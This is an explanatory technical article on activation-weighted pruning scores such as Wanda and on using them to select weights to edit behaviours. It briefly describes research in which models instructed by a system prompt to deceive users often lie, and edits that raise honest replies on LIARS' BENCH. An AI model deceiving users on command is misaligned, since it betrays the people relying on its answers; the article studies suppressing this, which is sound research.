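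Comparing scores within each row also worked better than comparing them across the whole matrix in every OPT and BLOOM model tested. For OPT-2.7B, perplexity was 14.22 with rows and 22.66 with the whole matrix.

Sun and colleagues also pruned two image classifiers, ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT-B, a transformer, using 4,096 training images as calibration data. In both, ranking weights across the whole layer worked slightly better than ranking them within each row. Since DeiT-B is a transformer, the architecture alone can't explain why ranking by row works better in language models. Wanda's score still beat magnitude on the classifiers, especially at 70% and 80% sparsity.

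### The original tests

In 2023, Sun and colleagues published their main results on the LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models. They used the same 128 sequences of C4 web text for Wanda and SparseGPT, and did not retrain the models. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of reading comprehension, inference, common sense and school science, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | LLaMA-7B accuracy | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-70B accuracy | LLaMA-2-70B perplexity |
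|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 59.99% | 5.68 | 67.08% | 3.12 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 46.94% | 17.29 | 60.93% | 4.98 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 54.94% | 7.22 | 67.28% | 3.98 |
| Wanda, 50% | 54.21% | 7.26 | 67.03% | 3.98 |
| Magnitude, 2:4 | 44.73% | 42.13 | 59.95% | 6.33 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 50.60% | 11.00 | 63.89% | 5.40 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 48.53% | 11.53 | 64.14% | 5.16 |

At 50% sparsity, Wanda roughly matched SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights. At 2:4 sparsity, Wanda's accuracy was about two points lower than SparseGPT's on LLaMA-7B but slightly higher on the 70-billion-parameter model.

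Wanda differs from the published magnitude baseline in two ways: its score includes the activation norm, and it ranks weights within each row instead of across the whole matrix. When both methods rank within rows, LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 13.41 with magnitude pruning and 7.26 with Wanda, so the activation norm still helps a lot, but part of the published gap comes from the grouping. On older models, the gap is too large for the grouping to matter much. Magnitude pruning raised the perplexity of OPT-13B from 10.13 to around 9,000 at only 20% sparsity, whereas Wanda gave a perplexity of 11.42 at 50%.

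Deleting half the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model left accuracy unchanged but raised perplexity by 28%. Losses were also larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, than on the seven easier tests. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its MMLU score from 52.08% to 39.27%, while its average on the seven tests fell by only 3.5 points. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance.

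A large pruned model can still be a better choice than a smaller unpruned one. At 50% unstructured sparsity, LLaMA-65B scored 66.67% on the seven tests, against 65.38% for the unpruned LLaMA-30B. With 2:4 sparsity, the pattern that brings the speedup, it scored 62.84%, below the unpruned LLaMA-30B.

Sun and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by retraining the pruned LLaMA-7B for three days on four GPUs, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Accuracy rose from 54.21% to 58.15%.

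### Newer models

Some later models have been harder to prune. *STADE* reports experiments on several generations of models, using the same C4 calibration data. At 50% sparsity, Wanda raised perplexity by 28% on LLaMA-7B, 17% on Qwen3-8B and 55% on Llama-3.1-8B. Under 2:4 sparsity, Wanda roughly doubled the perplexity of LLaMA-7B and more than tripled that of Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.24 to 22.87.

The widest recent comparison comes from Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, who pruned models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their perplexities include:

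| Model and pattern | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 50% | 5.84 | 150.9 | 8.76 | 7.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2:4 | 5.84 | 765.3 | 18.87 | 11.19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 50% | 1.34 | 40.27 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3 8B, 2:4 | 6.51 | 754.4 | 11.33 | 9.04 |
| Mistral 7B, 2:4 | 4.95 | 13.49 | 9.64 | 7.47 |

Wanda beats magnitude pruning in every row, usually by a wide margin, but it no longer matches SparseGPT. Some of SparseGPT's lead may come from the calibration data. Kong and colleagues calibrated on the training part of WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on the test part, which favours methods that, like SparseGPT, fit the surviving weights to the calibration text. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, Wanda's perplexity was slightly lower than SparseGPT's when Sun and colleagues calibrated on C4 (6.42 against 6.51), but slightly higher in Kong and colleagues'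 experiments (6.31 against 6.09).

The calibration data probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wanda also trails on tests unrelated to WikiText. On Llama 3.1 8B at 50% sparsity, it averaged 50.79% over six benchmarks, compared with 53.16% for SparseGPT and 61.52% for the unpruned model. On Mistral 7B with 2:4 sparsity, magnitude pruning had much worse perplexity than Wanda but a slightly higher benchmark average (42.12% against 41.49%). Both averages are so far below the unpruned model's 60.56% that their order may not mean much.

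### Above half

Most published successes stop at 50 or 60% sparsity. The sweep in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) goes further. For LLaMA-2-7B, with an unpruned perplexity of 5.47, it gives:

| Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.92 | 7.00 |
| 60% | 10.79 | 10.20 |
| 70% | 77.08 | 27.77 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119.4 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 |

Wanda stops working on this model somewhere between 60% and 70% sparsity. LLaMA-2-13B behaves almost the same way, with a perplexity of 8.39 at 60% and 45.19 at 70%. Much larger models tolerate more pruning. When Kong and colleagues used Wanda to prune models to 65% sparsity, perplexity rose from 3.12 to 5.89 for Llama 2 70B and from 5.12 to 18.81 for Llama 2 7B.

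The score is exact for one deletion, but the errors it omits accumulate as more weights are deleted. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, which seems to explain most of its lead. When Sun and colleagues kept Wanda's choice of weights in LLaMA-7B at 70% sparsity but added an adjustment step, perplexity fell from 84.50 to 29.65. That is close to SparseGPT's 27.77 in the table above, though the two figures are from different generations of the model.

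Even a perplexity of 29.65 is bad for a model that started at 5.68. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the best model with 80% of its weights removed was a LLaMA-2-70B pruned with SparseGPT, which had a perplexity of 25.86. An unpruned 7-billion-parameter model is smaller and has a much lower perplexity, so they suggest using a small dense model instead of pruning this heavily.

### Successors

Later methods change the score, adjust the surviving weights, or do both. Kong and colleagues tested several of them on Llama 2 7B:

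| Method | Adjusts surviving weights | 50% | 2:4 | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | no | 6.31 | 10.53 | 18.81 |
| RIA | no | 6.25 | 10.24 | 18.23 |
| Wisp | no | 6.25 | 9.52 | 14.61 |
| Wisp+ | no | 6.25 | 9.20 | 13.17 |
| SparseGPT | yes | 6.09 | 8.18 | 10.64 |
| ALPS | yes | 5.88 | 7.22 | 8.24 |

RIA, a relative-importance score from 2024, measures each weight's size relative to the other weights in its row and column, then factors in the activations. Its gains over Wanda here are small. ALPS, also from 2024, aims to reproduce each layer's output, as SparseGPT does, but it solves the problem more thoroughly and takes more computing time.

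Kong and colleagues propose two scores, Wisp and Wisp+. Wisp pairs tokens at random, subtracts one token's input from the other's, and uses the norm of these differences in place of the activation norm. The subtraction cancels any constant part of a channel. For two independent tokens, the average squared difference is twice the channel's variance, so Wisp is the standard-deviation score from *STADE* up to a constant factor. Kong and colleagues apply Wisp only to the gate and up matrices of the MLP. They confirm that computing it directly from centred activations works about as well.

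The two papers differ on where this statistic helps. *STADE* recommends it on theoretical grounds for the second layer of the MLP, and its experiment on OPT-125m supported this. When Kong and colleagues pruned one part of Llama 2 7B at a time to 2:4 sparsity, Wisp lowered perplexity from 6.79 to 6.64 for the gate and up matrices together, but raised it from 5.63 to 5.68 for the down matrix, which is the second layer. The differences are small, and nobody seems to have a theory that predicts both results.

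Wisp+ computes a separate statistic for each output, which corresponds to a row of the weight matrix. For each row, it finds the 0.5% of token pairs whose output values differ most relative to the distance between their inputs. It then multiplies each weight's size by the average absolute difference in the weight's input channel over those pairs. Two weights in the same column can therefore have different multipliers, unlike in Wanda. At 65% sparsity on Llama 2 7B, Wisp+ closed 68% of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT.

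Other successors reintroduce gradients. *Wanda++* (2025) computes them within one transformer block at a time, which avoids a backward pass through the whole model. It then tunes each block to keep its output close to the original. Pruning a 7-billion-parameter model takes about ten minutes. The related-work section of *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that Wanda++ improves perplexity over Wanda by up to 32%. This best-case figure reflects both the new score and the tuning step, so it doesn't show how much the score alone helps.

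*F-WANDA* (2026) uses squared gradients to decide where to delete more weights and where to delete fewer. At 50% sparsity, it matched Wanda on fluency and scored higher on MMLU, by 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for a 13-billion-parameter one. Under 2:4 sparsity, every group of four weights must lose two, so the two methods are identical.

At 50% sparsity, changing the score has brought modest gains, and adjusting the surviving weights can bring more. Sun and colleagues found no benefit from adjustment on LLaMA-7B at this sparsity, but *OPTIMA* (2025) reports one on Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller and newer model. Removing the weights chosen by Wanda gave a perplexity of 23.47, and refitting the surviving weights after the same deletions lowered it to 18.77.

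### Which text, and how much

Wanda needs very little calibration data. In Sun and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B, its perplexity was 7.26 with either 128 or 2,048 sequences. With a single sequence, it was 7.46 according to the appendix (7.66 in the main text), while SparseGPT's was worse, at 10.22. Wanda probably needs less data because it estimates one number per input channel, whereas SparseGPT also needs the relationships between every pair of channels. Results may be less stable on smaller models. In *OPTIMA*'s tests on Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda's perplexity showed no clear trend as it rose and fell between 32 and 256 samples.

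The kind of text matters more than the amount, although this was easy to miss. Williams and Aletras compared six sources of calibration text in 2024, at sparsities up to 50%, and found only modest differences in average accuracy on general tests. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, argue that the averages hid the effect. They pruned models to 60% and tracked four abilities separately, each as a percentage of the unpruned model's score. "General" covers word prediction and trivia. For Qwen2.5-7B pruned with Wanda, the results were:

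| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 63.94 | 89.62 | 8.65 | 28.20 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 54.75 | 89.30 | 34.45 | 52.91 |
| Mixture, mostly code | 62.66 | 88.37 | 47.43 | 37.94 |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 63.43 | 88.93 | 46.10 | 47.67 |

The choice of calibration text barely changes the common-sense scores but has a large effect on coding, where the model calibrated on C4 loses more than 90% of its ability. Calibrating on the equal mixture preserves much of that ability and barely lowers the other scores.

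On Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of text made less difference to Wanda. Code retention was 1.31% with C4 and at most 17% with any mixture or text source in the main comparison. The four single sources in that comparison gave overall averages within a point of one another, but the scores for general ability and code each varied by about seven points. SparseGPT was much more sensitive to the choice of text. Its overall retention on the same model ranged from 40% with C4 to 59% with the equal mixture, a spread more than four times as wide as Wanda's. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because SparseGPT uses the text twice, to choose which weights to delete and to adjust those that remain, though they note that the spread alone doesn't prove it.

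They also tested whether properties of the calibration text predict good pruning, using 15 sources. Of 48 correlations, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Models pruned with Wanda tended to have worse general ability when the text repeated more four-word phrases, with a correlation of −0.79. Repetitive text probably gives a narrow sample of each channel's activations.

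### What pruning says about high scores

Pruning tests the score by removing the lowest-scoring weights. Up to about 50% sparsity, these weights are mostly dispensable on text like the calibration data. The model's internal workings also seem to survive their removal fairly well. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They then applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into more interpretable parts. Autoencoders trained on the intact models still worked on the pruned ones, though slightly less well than autoencoders trained on the pruned models.

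However, whether a weight can be removed depends on the text. A weight that scores low on web pages may be needed for writing code, as the Qwen result shows.

Pruning leaves the highest-scoring weights in place. A weight can score high because one behaviour depends on it, or because its input channel is strong on everything the model reads. Both kinds should be kept, so a pruning method doesn't need to distinguish them, and good pruning results can't show which kind is more common at the top of the ranking.

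Xu and colleagues' results suggest that many important weights are shared between subjects. Calibrating Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems alone, instead of web text, raised its code retention from 8.65% to 34.45%. The scores did depend on the subject of the text, which is encouraging for anyone looking for the weights behind a particular behaviour. But the weights that the maths problems protected were evidently useful for code too. A high score on maths text is therefore weak evidence that a weight is specific to maths, and anyone editing the model needs a further comparison to tell maths-specific weights from shared ones.

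## How is a pruning score turned into a rule for choosing weights to edit?

To edit a behaviour, researchers score the weights on text that elicits it, then delete or rescale the highest-scoring weights, whereas pruning removes the lowest-scoring ones. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematical reasoning in *Math Neurosurgery*, using five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

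The highest-scoring weight in a layer is the one whose deletion would change the layer's output most on the chosen text. But deleting it may change the output just as much on any other text.

### Why one ranking is not enough

Christ and colleagues tried the plain inversion as a baseline, scoring the weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and setting the highest-scoring ones to zero. The models could no longer do maths, but their reading comprehension and general knowledge collapsed too. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting even the top 0.01% destroyed maths performance. That is still about 100,000 weights, and any super weights would probably be among them.

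Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran into the same problem when they studied lying in models. They wrote one set of prompts that asked for false answers and a matched set that asked for true ones. When they ranked weights using either set alone and edited the top-ranked weights, perplexity at least doubled, and in the worst case rose by a factor of 600,000.

The top weights for one task are mostly also the top weights for other tasks. In Llama 3.2 1B, Christ and colleagues took the top 15% of weights on maths problems and removed those that were also in the top 15% on a reading comprehension test. This left 1.84% of the model's parameters, so more than four-fifths of the top maths weights were shared. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a similar overlap between lying and truthful prompts, with 72% to 82% of the top 4% of weights on one set also in the top 4% on the other.

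An editor therefore needs reference data, which is text that does not call up the behaviour, as well as target data that does. Let $n_j^{\text{tar}}$ and $n_j^{\text{ref}}$ be the activation norms of channel $j$ on the two. For any one weight, the ratio of its scores is

$$\frac{|W_{ij}|\,n_j^{\text{tar}}}{|W_{ij}|\,n_j^{\text{ref}}} = \frac{n_j^{\text{tar}}}{n_j^{\text{ref}}} .$$

The weight's magnitude cancels. It affects how much the weight matters, but not which text it matters for. Any evidence that a weight is specific to the target data comes from its input channel, which it shares with every other weight in the same column of the weight matrix.

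### Set difference

MathNeuro, the method of Christ and colleagues, scores every weight twice. On the target data, it computes a channel's norm for each sample, adds up these norms, and multiplies the sum by the weight's magnitude. It then does the same on the reference data. Within each layer it lists the top K% of weights on each kind of data, and selects the weights that are on the first list but not the second:

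$$\text{selected} = \text{Top}_K(\text{target}) \setminus \text{Top}_K(\text{reference}).$$

Christ and colleagues took their target data from GSM8K or from MATH, a harder set of problems, and their reference data from RACE, a reading comprehension test, or from MMLU. They used 500 samples of each kind of data and tried values of K from 0.01% to 15%.

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) used the same rule in *CreativityNeuro* to look for weights behind divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers. Creativity is a property of answers, not questions, so there is no creative counterpart to GSM8K. They instead wrote six sets of short contrasting instructions, each with ten creative and ten uncreative prompts. The shortest set contrasts instructions like "Surprise me" with ones like "Be precise". The model only has to read these prompts, so nobody needs to collect or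 grade answers.

Set difference selects a weight if its score on target data is at least $\tau_{\text{tar}}$, the lowest score on the target list, and its score on reference data is below $\tau_{\text{ref}}$, the lowest score on the reference list. How far the scores are from these cutoffs makes no difference. If both cutoffs are 10, a weight that scores 10.1 on target data and 9.9 on reference data is selected, although its channel is only 2% more active on the target data. A weight that scores 100 on target data and 11 on reference data is not selected, although its channel is about nine times as active on the target data.

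As Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out, the rule also puts a ceiling on a weight's size. Rearranging the two conditions gives

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{tar}}}{n_j^{\text{tar}}} \;\le\; |W_{ij}| \;<\; \frac{\tau_{\text{ref}}}{n_j^{\text{ref}}} .$$

The rule excludes weights below this window because they matter too little on the target data. It also excludes weights above the window because they matter enough on the reference data to be on that list too, no matter how much larger their channel's activations are on the target data.

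Raising K lengthens both lists, so weights can leave the selection as well as join it. At K = 100%, the lists are identical and the selection is empty. When Christ and colleagues deleted the selected weights in Llama 3.2 1B, the damage to maths levelled off at a K of around 5%. Above 10%, maths accuracy began to recover, which they put down to the growing overlap between the lists.

Adding reference data for a capability does not necessarily protect that capability. Schapiro and colleagues' edits lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.1 points on average, so they used 20 MMLU prompts to build a second reference list and excluded every weight on it. This roughly halved the number of selected weights, yet MMLU accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that the weights for divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable, though they leave open whether the scoring method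 caused the result. The cutoff could be one reason, because excluding the top-ranked weights for MMLU still leaves those just below the cutoff open to editing, and together these may matter a lot.

One practical advantage of set difference is that it uses only the order of the scores within each kind of data, so it doesn't matter if the norms are larger overall for one kind, for example because its prompts are longer.

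### Graded contrast

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compare the two norms before they rank anything. They average each channel's per-prompt norms over the target prompts and over the reference prompts, and define the channel's contrast as

$$c_j = v\,n_j^{\text{tar}} - (1-v)\,n_j^{\text{ref}}, \qquad v = \frac{r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ is a positive number that the editor chooses. Dividing by $v$ gives $n_j^{\text{tar}} - n_j^{\text{ref}}/r$, so the contrast is positive exactly when

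$$\frac{n_j^{\text{tar}}}{n_j^{\text{ref}}} > \frac{1}{r}.$$

For lying they set $r = 0.37$, which makes $v$ about 0.27. A channel then has a positive contrast only if it is more than about 2.7 times as active on the prompts that ask for false answers. Each weight's score is its magnitude times the contrast of its channel:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,c_j .$$

The rule selects the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix. The ranking uses signed scores, so −5 ranks below zero.

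The two sets of prompts contain the same questions and differ in whether the model should answer truthfully. This comparison is better controlled than MathNeuro's, where a maths problem and a reading test also differ in subject, layout and length. But unlike set difference, graded contrast compares the sizes of the norms, so a difference in prompt length can shift the result. In these experiments, the prompts were too similar in length for this to move a channel across the threshold.

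In the lying experiments, the channels with positive contrast held only 0.1 to 0.8% of the weights. The rest of the 4% chosen for editing had scores at or just below zero. These weights, most of them tiny, had almost no effect by themselves.

With so few positive scores, a weight's magnitude often doesn't affect whether the rule selects it. All the weights in a column share one contrast, so if the positive-contrast channels make up less than 4% of a matrix, the rule selects every nonzero weight in their columns. Rescaling a whole column changes the layer's output in the same way as rescaling the input channel.

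In a related experiment on four models, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found positive scores only in the output matrices of attention and the down matrices of the MLP. The input channels of those matrices feed nothing else in the model, so deleting a column of a down matrix has the same effect as setting one hidden unit's activation to zero. Although graded contrast ranks weights, much of what it selects is therefore a set of channels.

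### The two rules on three weights

In a small example, three weights connect input channels A, B and C to one output, and each rule picks the two weights it scores highest. Channel B has large activations on all text, while A and C have smaller activations that increase on the target data.

| Channel | Target norm | Reference norm | Weight size | Target score | Reference score | Graded score, r = 0.37 |
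|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.12 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 1 | 100 | 90 | −38.7 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.70 |

The top two weights are B and A on target data, and B and C on reference data. Set difference selects only A. It removes B, as intended, but also leaves out C, whose channel is four times as active on target data as on reference data. Graded contrast selects A and C, whose ratios of 5 and 4 are above 2.7, and ranks B last at 1.1.

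If the weight on A drops from 0.9 to 0.5, A's target score falls to 5, below C's 8. Both lists then contain B and C, so set difference selects nothing. Graded contrast still selects A and C, with scores of 0.62 and 0.70.

Set difference also fails to select A if its weight is too large. At a weight of 1.5, A scores 15 on target data and 3 on reference data, so both A and B are on both lists and the selection is again empty. Set difference selects A only if its weight is between 0.8 and 1, the window given by the formula above with cutoffs of 8 and 2. Changing the weight doesn't change how much more active the channel is on target data than on reference data.

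### How strongly to edit

Once a rule has produced a mask $M$, with 1 for each selected weight and 0 for the rest, the edit is

$$W' = W \odot (1+\alpha M).$$

This multiplies each selected weight by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the others alone. A single number, the edit strength $\alpha$, covers everything from amplification to deletion and beyond:

| α | Selected weight becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
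| 1 | 2W | Doubled |
| 0.1 | 1.1W | Slightly amplified |
| −0.5 | 0.5W | Halved |
| −1 | 0 | Deleted |
| −1.25 | −0.25W | Sign reversed, at a quarter of the size |
| −2 | −W | Sign reversed, at full size |

If the layer's input stays the same, amplifying a set of weights by 10% changes the output a tenth as much as deleting them, in the opposite direction. Setting $\alpha$ to −1.25 changes the output 25% more than deleting them.

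Christ and colleagues deleted the selected weights to test whether maths performance depended on them, and multiplied them by factors between 1.01 and 1.1 to try to improve it. Factors above 1.1 did worse in early tests. On GSM8K, the best factor was about 1.1 for the smaller models but 1.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Schapiro and colleagues also amplified weights, starting with values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2. Values above 0.5 were too strong for two of their six models, so they also tried values as low as 0.01.

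To suppress lying, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from −0.25 to −1.25. Going past deletion, to values below −1, made little difference. When ordered to lie, the edited models answered honestly 84.6% of the time on average with $\alpha$ limited to −1, and 85.3% with the full range.

No formula gives the right $\alpha$. Because the score ignores signs, researchers have to try several values and test the edited models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues rejected any setting that raised perplexity by 15% or more. They also rejected settings that made the model noticeably less honest when told to be honest, or that merely pushed it towards always answering "true" or always "false". Of the remaining settings, they chose the one that produced the most honest answers on a validation set.

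### The argument behind graded contrast

The justification for $s_{ij}$ builds on the earlier bound from the triangle inequality. For output $i$ and a set of prompts, that bound is

$$B_i = |\alpha|\sum_j M_{ij}\,|W_{ij}|\,n_j .$$

If $n_j$ is the per-prompt norm averaged over a set of prompts, the average change in the output over those prompts is at most $B_i$. The target prompts and the reference prompts each have their own bound. A good edit should change the output a lot on the target prompts and only a little on the reference prompts.

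If every selected weight has a positive contrast, then $n_j^{\text{ref}} < r\,n_j^{\text{tar}}$ for each of them, and adding up gives

$$B_i^{\text{ref}} < r\,B_i^{\text{tar}} .$$

In the three-weight example, deleting A and C gives bounds of 17 on target data and 3.8 on reference data, a reference-to-target ratio of 0.22. Deleting B and A, the two weights that score highest on target data alone, gives bounds of 109 and 91.8, a ratio of 0.84.

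The ranking follows from the same bounds. Since

$$v\,B_i^{\text{tar}} - (1-v)\,B_i^{\text{ref}} = |\alpha|\sum_j M_{ij}\,s_{ij},$$

taking the highest scores in a matrix makes this weighted difference, added up over all outputs, as large as it can be for the given number of weights. Set difference has a bound of the same form when it uses the same norms, but with $\tau_{\text{ref}}/\tau_{\text{tar}}$ in place of $r$. The editor doesn't choose that ratio directly, and it can be greater than 1, in which case the bound offers no protection at all.

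The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares upper limits on the output changes, not the changes themselves. Contributions from different weights can cancel on one kind of text and add up on another. Deleting A and C removes terms with norms of 9 and 8 on target data. If those terms are proportional across tokens but opposite in sign, the output changes by only 1. On reference data the terms have norms of 1.8 and 2, and if they are proportional with the same sign, the output changes by 3.8. The edit would then affect the reference text almost four times as much as the target text, even though both bounds hold.

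The bound also assumes that the layer's input stays fixed, which is no longer true once the edit changes an earlier layer. The inequality with $r$ covers only weights with positive scores, and most of the selected 4% don't have them. Those weights are small but numerous, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues add a correction term that may not be small if the channels are strong on reference text. They present the bound as motivation and otherwise rely on experiments.

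### Set difference and graded contrast compared

In their main experiment, they ran set difference and graded contrast with both per-prompt and pooled norms, to separate the choice of rule from the choice of norm. They kept the options for prompts, edit strengths and acceptance checks the same. They tried both norms partly because *CreativityNeuro* does not make the exact form of its score clear. Read literally, its formula adds up absolute values over tokens, which would be the L1 norm, and neither version uses that norm.

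The test was LIARS' BENCH, in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. A reply counts as honest if it agrees with what the model answers without such an order. The percentages of honest replies were:

| Model | Unedited | Set difference, per-prompt | Set difference, pooled | Graded, per-prompt | Graded, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 65.9 | 78.9 | 93.5 | 90.0 |
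| Phi-4-mini | 69.8 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 93.1 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.2 | 80.9 | 75.6 | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50.4 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | none passed |

Graded contrast added an average of 13.6 points across the four models with a result in every column. The type of norm mattered much less. Set difference with pooled norms made Falcon and Qwen slightly less honest than before the edit.

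The average leaves out OLMo-2-1B, where no setting of graded contrast with pooled norms passed the checks. On that model, graded contrast with per-prompt norms was only 0.4 points ahead of the better version of set difference, which is well within the noise. The comparison may also favour graded contrast somewhat, because $r = 0.37$ and 4% both came from an earlier search on prompts that order the model to lie, and set difference had to use the same 4% as its cutoff. Schapiro and colleagues had tried cutoffs of up to 20% for their own task, so a cutoff chosen for lying might have reduced graded contrast's lead.

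Set difference also scored higher once, in a study of larger models. It reached 67.2% on OLMo-2-7B, against 60.3% for graded contrast, whose edit barely changed the model. In the paper's main comparison, which allowed edits stronger than deletion, graded contrast scored 72.5% on the same model and set difference scored 66.8%. On OLMo-2-13B, graded contrast led by 14 points. Graded contrast therefore does better on most of these models, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on the model and the settings.

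Set difference and graded contrast select almost entirely different weights. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either, and it was never above 0.04. This figure exaggerates the disagreement a little, because the selections differ in size. Set difference keeps only 0.7 to 1.1% of the weights after subtraction, while graded contrast always selects 4%, mostly tiny weights that set difference would never select. The index could not exceed about 0.28 even if the larger selection contained all of the smaller one.

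A better measure of overlap is the share of the weights that set difference selects that graded contrast also selects, which was 4 to 10%. A random 4% of all weights would include about 4% of set difference's selection, so the overlap is between chance level and about two and a half times chance, even though both rules start from the same scores and target the same behaviour.

### Choosing the threshold

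The value of $r$ matters more than the 4% budget, since it decides how many channels count as specific to the target data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried four values on three models, using the strongest result that passed their checks. These are the percentages of honest replies on LIARS' BENCH:

| r | Ratio a channel must exceed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
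| Unedited | – | 37.2 | 88.5 | 52.7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 65.5 | 95.4 | 53.1 |
| 0.37 | 2.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 60.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 66.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | none passed | none passed | none passed |

A low $r$ selects few channels, so the edit is safe but can be too weak. Deleting the selected weights at $r = 0.2$ raised Llama's perplexity by only 1%. A high $r$ selects channels that the model also relies on for other text. At $r = 0.6$, deletion more than doubled Llama's perplexity, and only the milder strengths of −0.25 and −0.5 passed the checks. At $r = 1$, even halving the selected weights raised perplexity more than tenfold on all three models.

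The three-weight example shows why $r = 1$ does so much harm. The contrast is then half the difference between the norms, or 4 for A, 5 for B and 1.5 for C. B now has the highest score, even though it is only 11% more active on target data, because its difference of 10 on a very strong channel exceeds A's difference of 8 on a weak one. When the prompts for falsehoods are longer than the truthful ones, length alone could also push many channels past a threshold of 1.

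Results with other scoring rules suggest that the threshold is the important part. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues divided the difference between a channel's two average norms by how much the norms vary from prompt to prompt. This score has no threshold, and most channels score positive. It averaged 66.3% honest replies over five models, close to the unedited level, and failed the checks on two of them. They also replaced the contrast with $n_j^{\text{tar}}/n_j^{\text{ref}} - 1/r$, which keeps the threshold but ignores how strong a channel is overall. It averaged 85.5%, against 85.0% for the original rule. Such similar results would be expected if the selection already includes nearly all the channels past the threshold, since their order then makes little difference.

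The best threshold also varies with the behaviour. For a second edit, meant to stop models from obeying orders to give sexist answers, only 0.02 to 0.12% of channels had a positive contrast at $r = 0.37$, compared with about 19 to 26% at $r = 0.9$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore chose $r$ and $\alpha$ together for each model by testing 36 combinations on validation prompts. Computing the scores takes only forward passes, but finding settings that work requires generating and grading replies from many edited models.

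## What have edits chosen this way changed, and at what cost?

Researchers have used activation-weighted scores to delete or improve models' maths ability, to make models more original, to stop them obeying orders to lie or be sexist, and to remove artistic styles and objects from an image generator. Most of these edits had the intended effect, but how useful they are depends on what else they damaged and on what simpler methods can achieve. Simpler methods include adding an instruction to the prompt and activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations without changing the weights.

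### Maths

Christ and colleagues measured maths ability on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in each prompt, and looked for damage on RACE and MMLU. In each of their five models, they deleted the weights selected by set difference and compared the result with deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights. They repeated this five times with different calibration samples.

The deletions removed most of the maths ability in every model, while reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as they did after random deletions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the deleted weights made up 1.84% of the model when the reference data came from RACE and 1.51% when it came from MMLU. Deleting the top-scoring maths weights without first excluding those on a reference list had ruined all three abilities.

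Editing the weights chosen with GSM8K, a maths test, also made performance collapse on three other maths tests, including the harder MATH problems. Performance mostly held up on five tests of language and common sense.

The choice of tests may exaggerate the contrast, though. GSM8K problems take several steps to solve, and one mistake can spoil the answer, while RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%. An edit that made the model slightly worse at writing any long chain of reasoning would therefore lower GSM8K scores most. Christ and colleagues also read some of the edited model's answers and found that it wrote coherently about reading and general knowledge questions but not about a maths problem. This is evidence against a general breakdown, but they give only a handful of examples.

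Amplifying the selected weights had smaller effects. With the best factor for each model, it raised GSM8K performance by 4 to 17% and MATH performance by 5 to 35%, with no meaningful loss on RACE or MMLU.

Some of the smaller GSM8K gains from amplifying weights could be luck. Christ and colleagues tested every model on the same 200 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Comparing the edited and unedited models on the same questions reduces this error, but the five repeats don't measure it because they vary only the calibration samples. The team also tried eight cutoffs and reported the best one, which tends to inflate small gains. Amplifying random weights sometimes helped too. The effect of deleting weights is much too large for these problems to explain.

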